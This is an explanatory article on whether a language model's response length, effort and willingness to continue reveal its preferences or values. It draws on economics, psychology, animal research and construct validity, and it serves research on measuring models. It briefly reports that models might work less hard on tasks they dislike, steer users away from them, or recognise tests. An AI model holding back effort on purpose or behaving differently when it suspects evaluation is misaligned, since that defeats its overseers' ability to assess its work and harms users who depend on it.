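# Response length, effort and willingness to continue as evidence of what a language model values

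## The signals and the claim made for them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their answers vary in ways the user didn't request: a model may write at length on one subject and briefly on another, put more effort into one task than another, or end one conversation sooner than a similar one. Some researchers treat this variation as possible evidence of what a model values, much as an economist infers a shopper's tastes from purchases. Such preferences could matter in practice because, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Revealed Preferences*, a model that prefers some tasks might work less hard on others or steer users away from them.

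Length is the simplest of these behaviours to measure, because every conversation log contains it. It is also easy to misread, partly because of how a model comes to write 400 words rather than 600.

### How a model produces length

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models generate text. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one of the most probable. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the computation, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes.

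Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, formally describe how a model generates text. At each position, the model computes a probability distribution over the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software then either takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random from the distribution. Raising a setting called temperature makes rare tokens turn up more often in random draws, while a temperature near zero almost always yields the most probable token. With random draws, the same prompt can produce answers of quite different lengths, so a researcher needs many runs before concluding much from a difference in length.

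The vocabulary includes a stop token, which marks the end of the answer. The loop has no target length, so the answer ends whenever the loop selects the stop token.

*Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) showed how much answer length depends on the stop token. The study took three open models and raised only the stop token's score as an answer grew longer. This cut the number of tokens by about a third, but 59% of the answers broke off mid-sentence or inside an unfinished structure. The full system also asked for about 200 words and applied the boost only at the end of a sentence or block. It cut tokens by 48%, while the quality score from a judging model fell from 8.42 to 8.04 out of 10. Neither method changed the models themselves, so any dispositions they had from training stayed the same.

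Answers also end for reasons unrelated to the stop token. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven stop reasons, only one of which is a natural end of turn. The others include a limit set by the developer, a call to an outside tool, and a refusal returned by safety classifiers. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) explains that when a limit applies, the recorded length is the smaller of the natural length and the cap. Under a 400-word cap, answers that would have run to 420 and 610 words are both recorded as 400 words.

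Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. OpenAI says in its guide to these models that the reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which the user pays for but cannot read. If the token limit is tight, the reasoning can use all of it before any visible text appears. Since a model's output can be counted with or without this reasoning, "response length" will mean the visible part only.

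Most language models still generate text one token at a time, from left to right. DiffusionGemma starts with a full block of positions and refines them together over several steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a case in which researchers asked it to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first step, before the wording was settled, the model had marked every position beyond the 55th as empty, and the final answer was 50 tokens long. The paper calls this one of the simplest departures from left-to-right order in the model.

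*The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) argues that the end of an answer reflects no intent, because the model selects the stop token in the same way as any word. The description of the mechanism is right, but a model asked to choose between task A and task B also answers by selecting a token in that way. If the mechanism rules out a preference behind the stop token, it rules out a preference behind everything a model does, and no experiment could test for one. The mechanism does show that length has many possible causes.

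### Four signals in one example

In an invented example, a user asks a model to write the abstract of a grant application for an animal shelter. In a separate conversation, the user makes the same request for a children's hospital, with the wording otherwise unchanged. The model writes 420 words for the shelter and 610 for the hospital.

The difference in *response length* is 190 words. Nothing more follows from the count itself.

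*Elaboration depth* is how much relevant detail, argument and qualification an answer contains. The extra 190 words might contain a budget and a plan for measuring results, or only the statement that the hospital needs money, made three times. Alyosify and colleagues found a real case of the gap between length and depth when they asked a small model, Mistral-7B, a question that called for five examples. One shortened answer broke off in the middle of the third example after 390 tokens, while another covered all five in 421. Without any intervention, the model used 618 tokens.

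*Effort* is how much work the model puts in, which researchers have to infer from tokens, tool calls, judged quality or accuracy. If the logs record 4,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and six web searches for the shelter's abstract, against 900 tokens and no searches for the hospital's, then the shelter's abstract took more work by those measures, even though it is shorter. Length and effort can also diverge in real models. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page for developers, describes a setting that controls how many tokens Claude uses for thinking, tool calls and text. On one recent model, Claude Fable 5.2, the setting "barely changes" reply length. On another, Claude Opus 5, it changes how much the model thinks but does not reliably shorten the visible answer.

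Studies measure effort in different ways. Wang and colleagues counted output tokens, including hidden reasoning, but acknowledged that exertion in a model might be more complicated. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had a judging model score the effort visible in each answer from 1 to 7 and recorded the token count separately, calling length a coarse proxy.

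*Willingness to continue* is whether a model stays in a conversation or task when it has a way to stop. Ending the abstract at word 420 is no evidence of this, because the model has only finished its turn and the user can still reply. A proper test needs a way to leave, such as the one Wang and colleagues provided in sessions of "free time", where models could use a terminal and the web for up to ten turns or stop by calling a tool named "done". For the grants, a researcher could keep asking for revisions and see whether the model quits the shelter's abstract sooner.

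Even an early exit may be an accident. Some of the weaker models in those free-time sessions got confused by the tools and quit. Anthropic also warns developers that Claude sometimes returns an empty answer after a tool has run, which would look like a loss of interest in a table of results. This often happens because the developer has added text straight after the tool's result, which sets up a pattern that Claude follows by ending its turn.

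### What the claim says, at three strengths

A *preference* here is a disposition to choose one thing over another. Wang and colleagues use the word this way to avoid the question of whether models are conscious. A *value* is a broader, stable disposition to favour some outcomes over others across different situations. A model that reliably picks the hospital's abstract over the shelter's has a preference. Before saying that it values children's health, we would expect to see the same tilt in its advice, its use of tools and its handling of tasks that don't involve grants. Nahum and colleagues use a definition from psychology, in which *motivation* is the process that starts, guides and sustains goal-directed behaviour. They too study what models do and report, and make no claim about inner experience.

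With those terms fixed, the claim that length or effort reveals values can mean three quite different things.

The modest version of the claim is that a signal such as length predicts something else about the model. Someone who knows that the hospital's abstract came out longer, for example, might predict that the model will check more facts in the hospital's budget. The usual test is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Nahum and colleagues asked models how motivated they were to do each of a large set of tasks, then compared these reports with the length of the models' answers and the effort judged to have gone into them. Reported motivation had a correlation of 0.18 to 0.30 with token count, depending on how and when they asked, and 0.31 to 0.44 with judged effort. Length therefore predicts reported motivation to some extent, but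 even a correlation of 0.30 leaves about 91% of the variation unexplained.

Prediction can also succeed when the model has no preference. Suppose that hospitals publish longer grant abstracts than animal shelters do, and that the model has learned this convention. The length of its abstract would then predict the length of its cover letter very well.

A stronger claim is that the signal *ranks* what the model prefers. On this reading, 610 words against 420 means that the model would rather do the hospital's abstract, and ordering tasks by length roughly orders them by preference. But length also depends on what a task requires. When Alyosify and colleagues tried Mistral-7B on eight subjects, its ordinary answers ran to 784 tokens for programming and 183 for mathematics, more likely because the programming question needed a lot of code than because the model preferred programming. Training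 further distorts the order through length bias, the tendency of human raters and of automated scorers trained on their judgements to favour longer answers regardless of quality. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that a response one standard deviation (the typical distance of a set of values from their average) longer wins 60% of the time.

The strongest version of the claim is that the prospect of helping sick children caused the model to write more. To test this, an experimenter has to change who benefits and keep everything else the same. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a set-up like this for choices between tasks. It presents the same task in several frames: a user needs the result, a third party will use it, the model does it for its own interest, nobody will read it, or the model may choose freely.

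A model can also have a motive to write more without preferring the task. Nahum and colleagues found that a warning about losing money consistently made answers longer. It would be strange to conclude that the models liked the task better, since people also work hard under threat.

Whether length can support any of these readings depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what researchers claim it measures. The ranking version can at least be checked against an obvious standard, the order in which the model itself chooses.

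### How choices become a ranking

In a forced choice, the model sees two options and must take one. Wang and colleagues made the choice count by telling the model to name its pick on the first line and then carry it out. Each trial yields a win for one option and a loss for the other. The Bradley–Terry model turns a pile of such results into scores. It gives every option *i* a number b_i and assumes that

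P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j)))

where P(i over j) is the chance that the model picks *i* when *j* is the alternative. Equal scores give 50%. As the gap widens, the chance climbs towards 100% without reaching it. Fitting the model means searching for the set of scores that makes the observed choices most probable, usually with a mild pull towards zero so that an option with a perfect record does not get an infinite score.

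Many papers convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess by multiplying each b by 400/ln 10, or about 174. A gap of 600 Elo points is then about 3.45 in the original units, so the chance of picking the higher option is 1/(1 + exp(−3.45)), or about 97%. For gaps of 200 and 400 points, the chance is 76% and 91%. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question was typically more than 600 points.

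In the grants example, if the model picks the hospital's abstract over the shelter's in 76 trials out of 100, the hospital sits 200 points above the shelter. If the shelter also beats a town library in 76 trials out of 100, the library sits 200 points below the shelter, and the formula predicts that the hospital will beat the library 91% of the time. That prediction can be wrong, and the library might even beat the hospital, which gives a cycle with no highest or lowest option. Bradley–Terry still assigns scores when the choices form a cycle, so Wang and colleagues report separately how often this happens in sets of three options.

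Thurstone's variant assumes that an option's appeal varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. It computes the chance that one option beats another from the distance between the centers of their curves and the curves' spread.

Models often favour an option because of its position on the page. On a set of occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 Elo points, or odds of about 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order and fitted an extra term for position. Without such a correction, a ranking can mostly reflect the order in which the options appeared.

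The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 100 to all of them changes no prediction, so a high score shows only that the model picks that task over the others, and it might still prefer to do none of them. *Social Priors* deals with this by letting the model opt out and setting the score of that option to zero. A positive score then means that the model would rather do the task than decline it.

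Once the tasks have scores, a researcher can compute the correlation between each task's rank and the average length of the model's answers to it. This requires dozens of tasks and many answers to each. The two grant abstracts alone would not be enough, because any two points lie on a straight line.

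## When behaviour reveals a preference: economics, psychology and animal research

Fitting scores to a model's choices takes only arithmetic, but reading those scores as preferences assumes that whoever picks one thing over another prefers it. Economists built a theory of consumers on that assumption in the 1930s, and they and philosophers have argued ever since about when it holds. Psychologists and biologists approached a related problem by asking how hard a person or an animal will work for something.

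### What a purchase reveals

Economists used to explain purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could observe. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed doing without it. *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* quotes Samuelson's hope of "dropping off the last vestiges of utility analysis" and relying only on terms that describe observable behaviour.

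A shopper who buys basket x when basket y costs no more reveals a preference for x over y. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, write this condition as px ≥ py, where p stands for the prices at the time of purchase and px for the cost of basket x at those prices. Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, a shopper who has revealed a preference for x over y should not reveal a preference for y over x in any other purchase.

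Suppose that bread costs $1 a loaf and milk $2 a bottle, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 loaves and 4 bottles when 4 loaves and 2 bottles would have cost $8. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends $10 on 4 loaves and 2 bottles, although the first basket would now have cost $8. The shopper has chosen each basket when the other was affordable, so no fixed ranking can explain both purchases.

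A shopper who buys 6 loaves and 2 bottles in the first week, then 2 loaves and 6 bottles in the second, passes the test, but only because the shopper never had a choice between the two baskets. Each basket would have cost $14 in the other week, over the $10 budget.

Choices can also contradict each other through a longer chain, as when someone takes A over B, B over C, and C over A without reversing any pair. Afriat (1962), in *Preference Scales and Expenditure Systems*, states the hypothesis that such a chain would refute, which is that a consumer has one preference order over all possible baskets and buys the best basket each budget allows. In 1967 Afriat worked out which finite records of purchases fit this hypothesis. The condition, which Afriat called cyclical consistency, covers chains of any length. If a chain of purchases ranks x above y, then x must not have been strictly cheaper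 than y on the day the shopper bought y.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand give an equivalent condition in numbers. A record passes exactly when a researcher can attach a number V to every purchase so that

V(x) ≥ V(y) whenever px ≥ py, and V(x) > V(y) whenever px > py

where x is the basket the shopper bought at prices p and y is any other basket in the record. The theorem also assumes that some small change to any basket would always improve it. Without that assumption, a shopper who is indifferent to everything would fit any record at all.

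Language models usually sample their answers, so some reversals will occur by chance, and many models would fail a strict test of this kind. The Bradley–Terry scores are a version of V that tolerates this noise. But a good fit, like passing Afriat's test, shows only that some ranking is compatible with the choices.

This definition limits what length can show. When the user asked for the hospital's abstract, the model could have written a different hospital abstract, including one of 420 words. It could not have written the shelter's abstract instead, because that request came in a separate conversation. Like the two $14 baskets, the two abstracts were never options in the same choice. So the 610 words reveal, at most, a preference for a longer hospital abstract over a shorter one.

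### Beliefs and motives behind a choice

Samuelson wanted a theory based on choices alone. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that this is impossible, because nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* retells Sen's best-known example. A guest takes nothing when only one apple is left on the table, to avoid looking greedy, but takes an apple when there are more. The guest has chosen nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, even though the guest's aims stayed the same. Sen calls this menu dependence, meaning that what someone picks can depend on what else is on offer.

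Learned conventions about how long a text should be can mislead an observer in the same way as the guest's manners.

Another objection, raised by the philosopher Daniel Hausman among others, is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) gives the example of Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would predict Sam's next meal badly. Sam's choice alone doesn't show which combination of preference and belief produced it.

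*Private and Public Preferences* (1990) considers a person who joins a riot against the government. Joining shows that the person preferred rioting to staying out of it, but it doesn't show that they want a new government. They may have joined only because staying on the sidelines looked dangerous.

We can sometimes infer a preference from a choice based on a mistaken belief if we know what the belief is. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* gives the example of a person who has just watched a coin land heads six times in a row. Offered two bets on the next flip, the person picks the one that pays blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads. After six tails, the same person picks the reverse. These choices make sense if the person commits the gambler's fallacy and thinks that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Both choices then put blueberries on the side the person thinks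 is more likely, so the person evidently likes blueberries better. But if the person just enjoys betting that the coin will change sides, we can't infer anything from the choices about which berries the person prefers.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, built this lesson into a method for language models. They gave medical cases to versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 and asked for a decision: ill, not ill, or defer. To work out how a model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, they needed its belief about the patient. Leaving deferral aside, a model that minimises its expected cost will diagnose illness when

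p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

where p is the probability it gives to illness, c_FN the cost it puts on missing one, and c_FP the cost it puts on a false alarm. Suppose that the model diagnoses illness. If it put the chance of illness at 20%, it must treat a miss as more than four times as bad as a false alarm. If it put the chance at 60%, the same diagnosis fits any model that treats a miss as more than two-thirds as bad. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked for the probability in a separate prompt before fitting the costs. The method works only if the stated probability is close to whatever drives the decision, so they also checked that other ways of asking for it gave similar results.

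Response length has the same two unknowns. A model might write more for the hospital because it favours the hospital, or because it has learned that people who fund hospitals expect more detail.

Revealed preference theory still has defenders. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need some facts about beliefs, but only to describe the options. On this view, economists would record that Sam chose "a spoon of avocado cream". Thoma calls this a limited mentalism and argues that preference itself can remain a matter of behaviour. According to Beck, Thoma requires the descriptions to agree with the agent's beliefs about the options and to include any feature that would change the agent's choice if the agent believed it present or absent.

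Beck replies that the rule about features still relies on preferences, because the features that would change a choice are the ones the agent's preferences respond to. An economist who looks for those features is therefore already studying motives under another name. Beck also raises an older objection, that a purely behavioural notion of preference can't explain a choice. Under that notion, "I chose the vegetarian dish because I preferred it" would mean only that I chose it because I chose it.

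Beck seems to be right on this last point, at least about the claim that a value *caused* a model to write more, because a cause has to be something other than the behaviour it explains. It needn't be a conscious feeling, though. Beck favours functionalism, which identifies a preference with whatever inner state plays the right part in producing choices, and software could in principle have such a state.

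The disagreement also matters in practice. Beck considers someone who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings. An observer who sees only ordinary days will conclude that the person always chooses coffee. That fits every choice so far but gets the mechanism wrong, so the observer will wrongly predict coffee before the next important meeting. A ranking built from thousands of a model's choices could fail in the same way if every choice came from the same kind of prompt.

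### Effort as a price

Animals can't say what they want, and a choice between two options shows which one an animal picks but not how much it matters to the animal. To measure that, researchers who study animal welfare make the animal work to reach each option. In a 2001 experiment, Georgia Mason and colleagues let farmed mink reach several compartments through doors loaded with weights. One compartment had a pool of water, another an extra nest site, another toys, and one was empty. The mink pushed hardest for the pool.

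The effort an animal puts into pushing a heavy door is informative because it takes energy, and time the animal could spend on something else. A mink that is nearly indifferent to water should give up when the door gets heavy, while one that badly wants to swim should keep pushing. Mink might also push doors out of curiosity, so a researcher needs the empty compartment to separate the appeal of the pool from the appeal of getting through a door.

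In the progressive-ratio schedule, which William Hodos introduced for rats in 1961, a rat presses a lever for rewards, and each reward in a session takes more presses than the last. In a hypothetical schedule that starts at 5 presses and adds 5 each time, a rat that gives up partway to the twelfth reward has a breaking point of 55, the last requirement it completed. Its 11 rewards took 330 presses. If the same rat has a breaking point of 25 for a weaker sugar solution, the difference shows how much harder it will work for the stronger one.

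Even a breaking point depends on more than how much an animal values the reward. A hungrier rat presses more for the same food, a weak or tired rat presses less, and a stimulant drug may increase pressing in general. Researchers therefore compare rewards in the same animal under similar conditions, because a single breaking point means little on its own.

The psychologist Edward Deci used a milder test with people. In work from 1971, he had students solve a block puzzle and paid some of them. The experimenter then left the room for eight minutes, and the student could continue the puzzle, read magazines or do nothing. Deci measured how long each student kept at the puzzle. Psychologists call this free-choice persistence and use it as a sign of intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake.

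Eight minutes of puzzles isn't tiring, but a student who spends the time on them gives up the chance to read the magazine. The inference that the student enjoys the puzzles depends on this lost alternative and on the absence of any payment for continuing, since a student who expected a dollar for each solution might go on without enjoying it at all. It also depends on the student believing that the experimenter isn't watching, because a student who suspected otherwise might keep going to make a good impression.

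Response time works quite differently. People who choose between two snacks tend to take longer when they like both about equally, so a slow choice suggests a *weak* preference. The extra second costs them almost nothing, and the inference comes instead from a theory of how decisions happen. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence for the two options accumulates with random noise until the total reaches a threshold on one side or the other. If the thresholds lie at +a and −a, the noise has unit size, and v is the speed at which the evidence drifts towards the preferred option, the average time is

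T = (a / v) × tanh(a × v)

A larger gap in liking between the options means a faster drift, v, and a shorter time to answer, T. When a = 1, T is close to 1 if the options are nearly equal and v is close to 0, and it falls to about 0.48 when v is 2.

More work can therefore be a sign of either a strong preference or a weak one. Many lever presses for food suggest that a rat wants the food, while a long deliberation between two foods suggests that it has little preference between them. Hidden reasoning in a language model could resemble either case. If a model reasons for 4,000 tokens before picking the shelter over the hospital, we might take this as a sign of a close call. If it spent the same 4,000 tokens improving the shelter's abstract, that would look more like effort on the shelter's behalf. The close-call reading is only an analogy, because a language model may not choose by anything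 like drift and thresholds.

### An ordinary long answer under three conditions

Methods that infer a preference from what someone sacrifices differ in almost every detail, but they share three requirements. The subject must have a real alternative, so that taking one thing means passing up another. Getting the chosen thing must require some sacrifice. The subject must also believe that the choice will have consequences, or the sacrifice and the alternative can't affect what it chooses. Methods based on response time partly avoid the need for a sacrifice, but they then rely on a detailed theory of how the subject decides.

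A model that gives an ordinary long answer could have given a shorter one by selecting the stop token earlier. It usually could not have worked on something else, which is the alternative that would bear on its values. Deci's students could turn to magazines, but a model answering a prompt is closer to a student taking an exam with one question.

It is harder to judge what a model believes its answer will do. In one sense the answer always has a consequence, since its words go to the user. But a longer abstract would reveal concern for sick children only if the model also treated extra words as likely to help them. It may have learned instead that busy grant committees prefer short abstracts, in which case a model that strongly favoured the hospital would write less.

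Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested. Wang and colleagues think this threatens their experiments less than most, because a model that picks a task then has to work on it whether or not it suspects a test, and because most of the choices they offer have no obviously right answer. This is a good defence for choices between tasks, but it is weaker for length, since a model that suspects a test could easily assume that the graders want a thorough answer.

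Economists call a survey consequential when respondents believe that it matters. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) asked how this and related ideas apply to language models. They conclude that consequentiality has no direct counterpart, because it presupposes someone with something at stake. They suggest that researchers can instead test whether a model's answers change when it is told that someone will act on its advice.

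### Whether tokens cost a model anything

The comparison with mink and rats depends on the model giving something up when it writes more, and there is a straightforward argument that it doesn't. Writing doesn't tire a model the way work tires a rat's muscles, because the model's parameters are the same after the six-hundredth word as after the first. The company that runs the model pays for the electricity, and the user pays for the tokens and waits for them. The model also doesn't lose another opportunity by continuing to write. An extra 190 words for the hospital takes nothing away from the shelter, whose abstract belongs to another conversation.

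A model can still respond to a cost that someone else pays. Alexander and Kling asked six models to advise a household on how to vote on cleaner rivers and lakes, at taxes from $20 to $3,000 a year. When the household's income was $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round runs, even at the highest tax. Claude Sonnet 5 voted yes less often as the tax rose, and never at $3,000. Sonnet answered much more like someone with a budget, but the household would pay the tax, so sensible responses to a price in a prompt don't show that anything is a burden to the model itself. Alexander and Kling note that a well-learned rule of thumb could produce the same pattern.

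However, a model does operate under limits. A developer can cap the tokens in an answer. The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, is finite, so a long answer leaves less room for later turns. Some developers also penalise length in training, which could give a model a lasting tendency to avoid extra words.

Some of these limits are more persuasive than others. A cap can influence a model's choice only if the model has some information about it. Wang and colleagues allowed models without hidden reasoning 4,096 tokens per answer and reasoning models 16,384, and saw no reasoning model reach its limit. On occupational tasks they cut answers off at 300 tokens without telling the model, so it could not take the cap into account. The context window is a weak constraint because many current models can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, and 190 words is a tiny share of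 that.

A trained penalty is the best candidate for a penalty on tokens. The model doesn't need to know about any limit, because training has already built the trade-off into its behaviour. Fatigue in animals is a rough parallel, since it evolved and limits wasted energy. Wang and colleagues found that models choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task is tedious than when it is creative. This finding could support a penalty on tokens, but it counts against a uniform one. If every token carried the same penalty, a long list of metaphors would be as unattractive as an equally long list of temperature conversions.

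A small calculation shows what a penalty would add. Suppose that an answer of L words is worth a × ln L to the model, so that each extra word adds less than the one before, and that every word carries a cost c. The net value is

a × ln L − c × L

and it is highest at L = a/c. If c is the same for both grants, lengths of 610 and 420 words imply that *a* is about 45% larger for the hospital. If c is zero, the formula has no highest point and more words are always better. The answer must then end for a reason outside the formula, such as having nothing left to say. Without a cost, length can show where an answer stopped being useful, but not how much the model would have given up to make it longer.

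Even with a penalty, it is far from clear that *a* measures a value. It could equally reflect how much there is to say about a hospital, or how much extra detail human raters rewarded in similar texts. The penalty may also differ between kinds of task, in which case using a single c gives the wrong answer. Training may well have penalised extra tokens, but an outside observer doesn't know how large that penalty is or what the model gains by using more of them.

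### Dividing a fixed budget

A researcher could make the trade-off explicit by giving two tasks one shared word limit. The model would get both grants in a single request, with 1,000 words for the two abstracts combined, and software would delete anything beyond the limit. Each word spent on the hospital would then leave one fewer for the shelter. A practice round showing the software cutting an overlong draft short would give the model good evidence that the limit is real. Since models count words imprecisely, the software could also report how many remain after each paragraph.

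A single split would be weak evidence, because a model might give each abstract 500 words out of habit. Changing the prices makes the test harder to pass by accident. Suppose the budget is 1,200 points. In one version a hospital word costs 2 points and a shelter word costs 1, and in the other the prices are swapped. A model that writes 450 words for the hospital and 300 for the shelter when hospital words are expensive, then 700 and 250 when they are cheap, has chosen consistently with a single ranking. It has also given the hospital more words at double the price, which habit alone would hardly explain.

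Now suppose that the model writes 500 words for the hospital and 200 for the shelter when hospital words count double, but 200 for the hospital and 500 for the shelter when shelter words count double. Each split would have used only 900 points in the other version, so the choices violate the weak axiom, as the shopper's choices of bread and milk did. The model probably took "counts double" to mean "matters more", in which case the result would be evidence of a misunderstanding rather than of a preference between the hospital and the shelter.

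Researchers could also let the model return unused points. If it returns some while both abstracts still lack important details, that would be some evidence that it prefers to avoid writing itself.

The model's beliefs could also explain a consistent split. The model may give the hospital more words because it expects a hospital's application to need them, or because it guesses that the user cares more about children than about dogs. A researcher could adapt Yamin and colleagues' approach to check this by asking the model, in separate conversations, how many words each abstract needs and which one the user would put first. If those answers predict the split, the researcher doesn't need to assume that the model prefers the hospital.

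## What would make response length a valid measure of value

We can't test response length as a measure of value by comparing it with known values, because there is no language model whose values we already know. Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as anxiety. Since the 1950s they have dealt with it by gathering several kinds of indirect evidence that a test measures the intended trait, a property they call construct validity.

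Researchers who evaluate language models have often skipped this work. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences, each of which introduced a benchmark, or standard test, for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

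### Repeating the measurement

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. A researcher can test the reliability of response length by running the same prompt again (what psychologists call a test–retest check) or by rewording the prompt without changing its meaning (a parallel-forms check).

Poor reliability limits how well response length can measure value. Lin (2027) explains in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a measure's observed correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. If the reliability of length is 0.40, its observed correlation with preference can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63, even if the two would correlate perfectly without measurement error.

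The length of a model's answer to the same prompt varies quite a lot from one attempt to the next. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, had two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answer each prompt 16 times. Answers typically differed from the prompt's median length by 12% to 18%, depending on the model and the kind of task. For six example prompts, the longest answer was between two and four times the median. For an abstract of about 600 words, the typical deviation would be 70 to 110 words, so chance alone could account for a good part of the 190-word gap between the hospital's abstract and the shelter's.

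More runs solve this part of the problem. If one answer has a reliability of r, the average of k answers has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single answer has a reliability of r = 0.40, the average of ten answers has a reliability of about 0.87, which raises the ceiling on the correlation from 0.63 to 0.93. Alexander and Kling point out that such repetition is easy with a model. It is harder to check whether a result holds in a new version of the model. Two of the models they tested were available only under undated names, so a later run might reach a different model.

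Rewording the prompt is a bigger problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports that reworded prompts produced median lengths ranging from 0.74 to 3.01 times the baseline. But some of those prompts changed more than the wording. The prompt with the shortest answers gave the model the persona of a poet, which could easily change how much there is to write.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) found much less sensitivity to the prompt. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each, and counted the ideas. The choice of model explained 51% of the variation in that count, repeated sampling explained 34%, and the prompt explained only 4%. A count of ideas isn't a word count, and none of the prompts was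 about quantity. Still, the result suggests that researchers can keep this source of error fairly small by sticking to plain paraphrases and averaging over several of them.

The preferences that length is compared against need the same check. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' choices. No measure of length could consistently agree with a ranking that changes when the options are relabelled.

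### Agreement, independence and prediction

Content validity is the degree to which a measure covers every important part of what it is meant to measure. A value has to show across different situations, so grant abstracts alone can't give a measure of it content validity. Collecting a thousand more abstracts would make the word count more reliable, but it would still cover only one kind of situation. At best, response length can be one of several items in a test of the value.

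Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same thing. One test is to compare average response lengths with a ranking from forced choices. The methods should differ substantially, since visible words and total tokens will tend to agree because the total includes the visible words. Even two sensible methods can disagree. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved a $3,000 tax in every yes-or-no vote, but when Alexander and Kling asked for the highest tax it would accept, its median answers were $575 to $1,650.

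A measure also needs discriminant validity, meaning it should be nearly unrelated to things it isn't supposed to measure. Length, for example, should be nearly unrelated to the difficulty of the task and the genre of the text. Psychologists often use a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways, to test both convergent and discriminant validity. Suppose that word counts have a correlation of 0.25 with a model's choices between causes and 0.60 with experts' ratings of how hard each task is. The stronger correlation with difficulty would suggest that length mostly measures difficulty, although the 0.25 would look mildly encouraging on its own.

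*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a matrix of this kind to compare a new questionnaire for models with a standard human personality test. It also checked the questionnaire against several objective criteria, including response length. Length is a reasonable criterion for a trait like talkativeness, but for most traits it would need its own validation.

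Failures of discriminant validity can be hard to spot. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined methods that extract a few general abilities from many models' benchmark scores, and found that the main "ability" was often a proxy for model size. Similarly, someone who extracted a common factor from answer lengths across hundreds of tasks and called it preference could actually be measuring genre.

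Criterion validity is a measure's agreement with another measure that is closer to the truth. Economists who ask people what they would pay for cleaner water can sometimes compare the answers with real payments. Alexander and Kling argue that this comparison has no direct counterpart for a model, because a model never pays. The nearest substitute is checking whether what a model says matches what it does. For length, the criterion could be which abstract the model picks when it has to carry out its choice, or how many facts it later checks in each budget. A word count that predicted only other word counts would be very weak evidence of what the model values.

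They say the same of incentive compatibility, the requirement that a survey's format reward truthful answers. They instead check whether a test rewards a model for telling users what they want to hear. Length does badly on this check. Because of length bias, training may have rewarded long answers on every subject, in which case a model would write at length whether or not it favoured the cause.

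Theoretical validity, one part of the economists' framework, transfers unchanged. It means that answers respond to what should matter, in the right direction, and ignore what shouldn't. A well-known example is the scope test, in which a larger good should be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it contains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed one version of this test in five of eight comparisons, putting a lower value on cleaner water across a whole region than in the local area inside it.

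A simple scope test for length would compare two prompts, one promising that a winning abstract will pay for the treatment of 10 children, and the other that it will pay for the same 10 and 990 more. If length reflects how much the model values the outcome, the second prompt shouldn't produce shorter abstracts. Passing would still be weak evidence that length measures value, because the model could have learned to write more around bigger numbers. Alexander and Kling make the same point about their own tests, which can show that a model's answers are coherent but not that they are correct.

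### Separating the preference from the task

Lin cites a stricter view of validity, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues. A measure is valid only if the attribute really exists in whatever is under test, and if changes in the attribute *cause* changes in the score. For length, a regression can express the causal part as a single number:

length = m + t + b × u + e

Here m is the model's usual response length, t is what the task adds or subtracts, and e is the error, including random variation between runs. The utility of the outcome, u, comes from a ranking of the same model's choices, and b is the number of extra words for each additional point of utility. If b is zero, a stronger preference doesn't make the answer longer. The utilities have no natural zero, but this affects only m.

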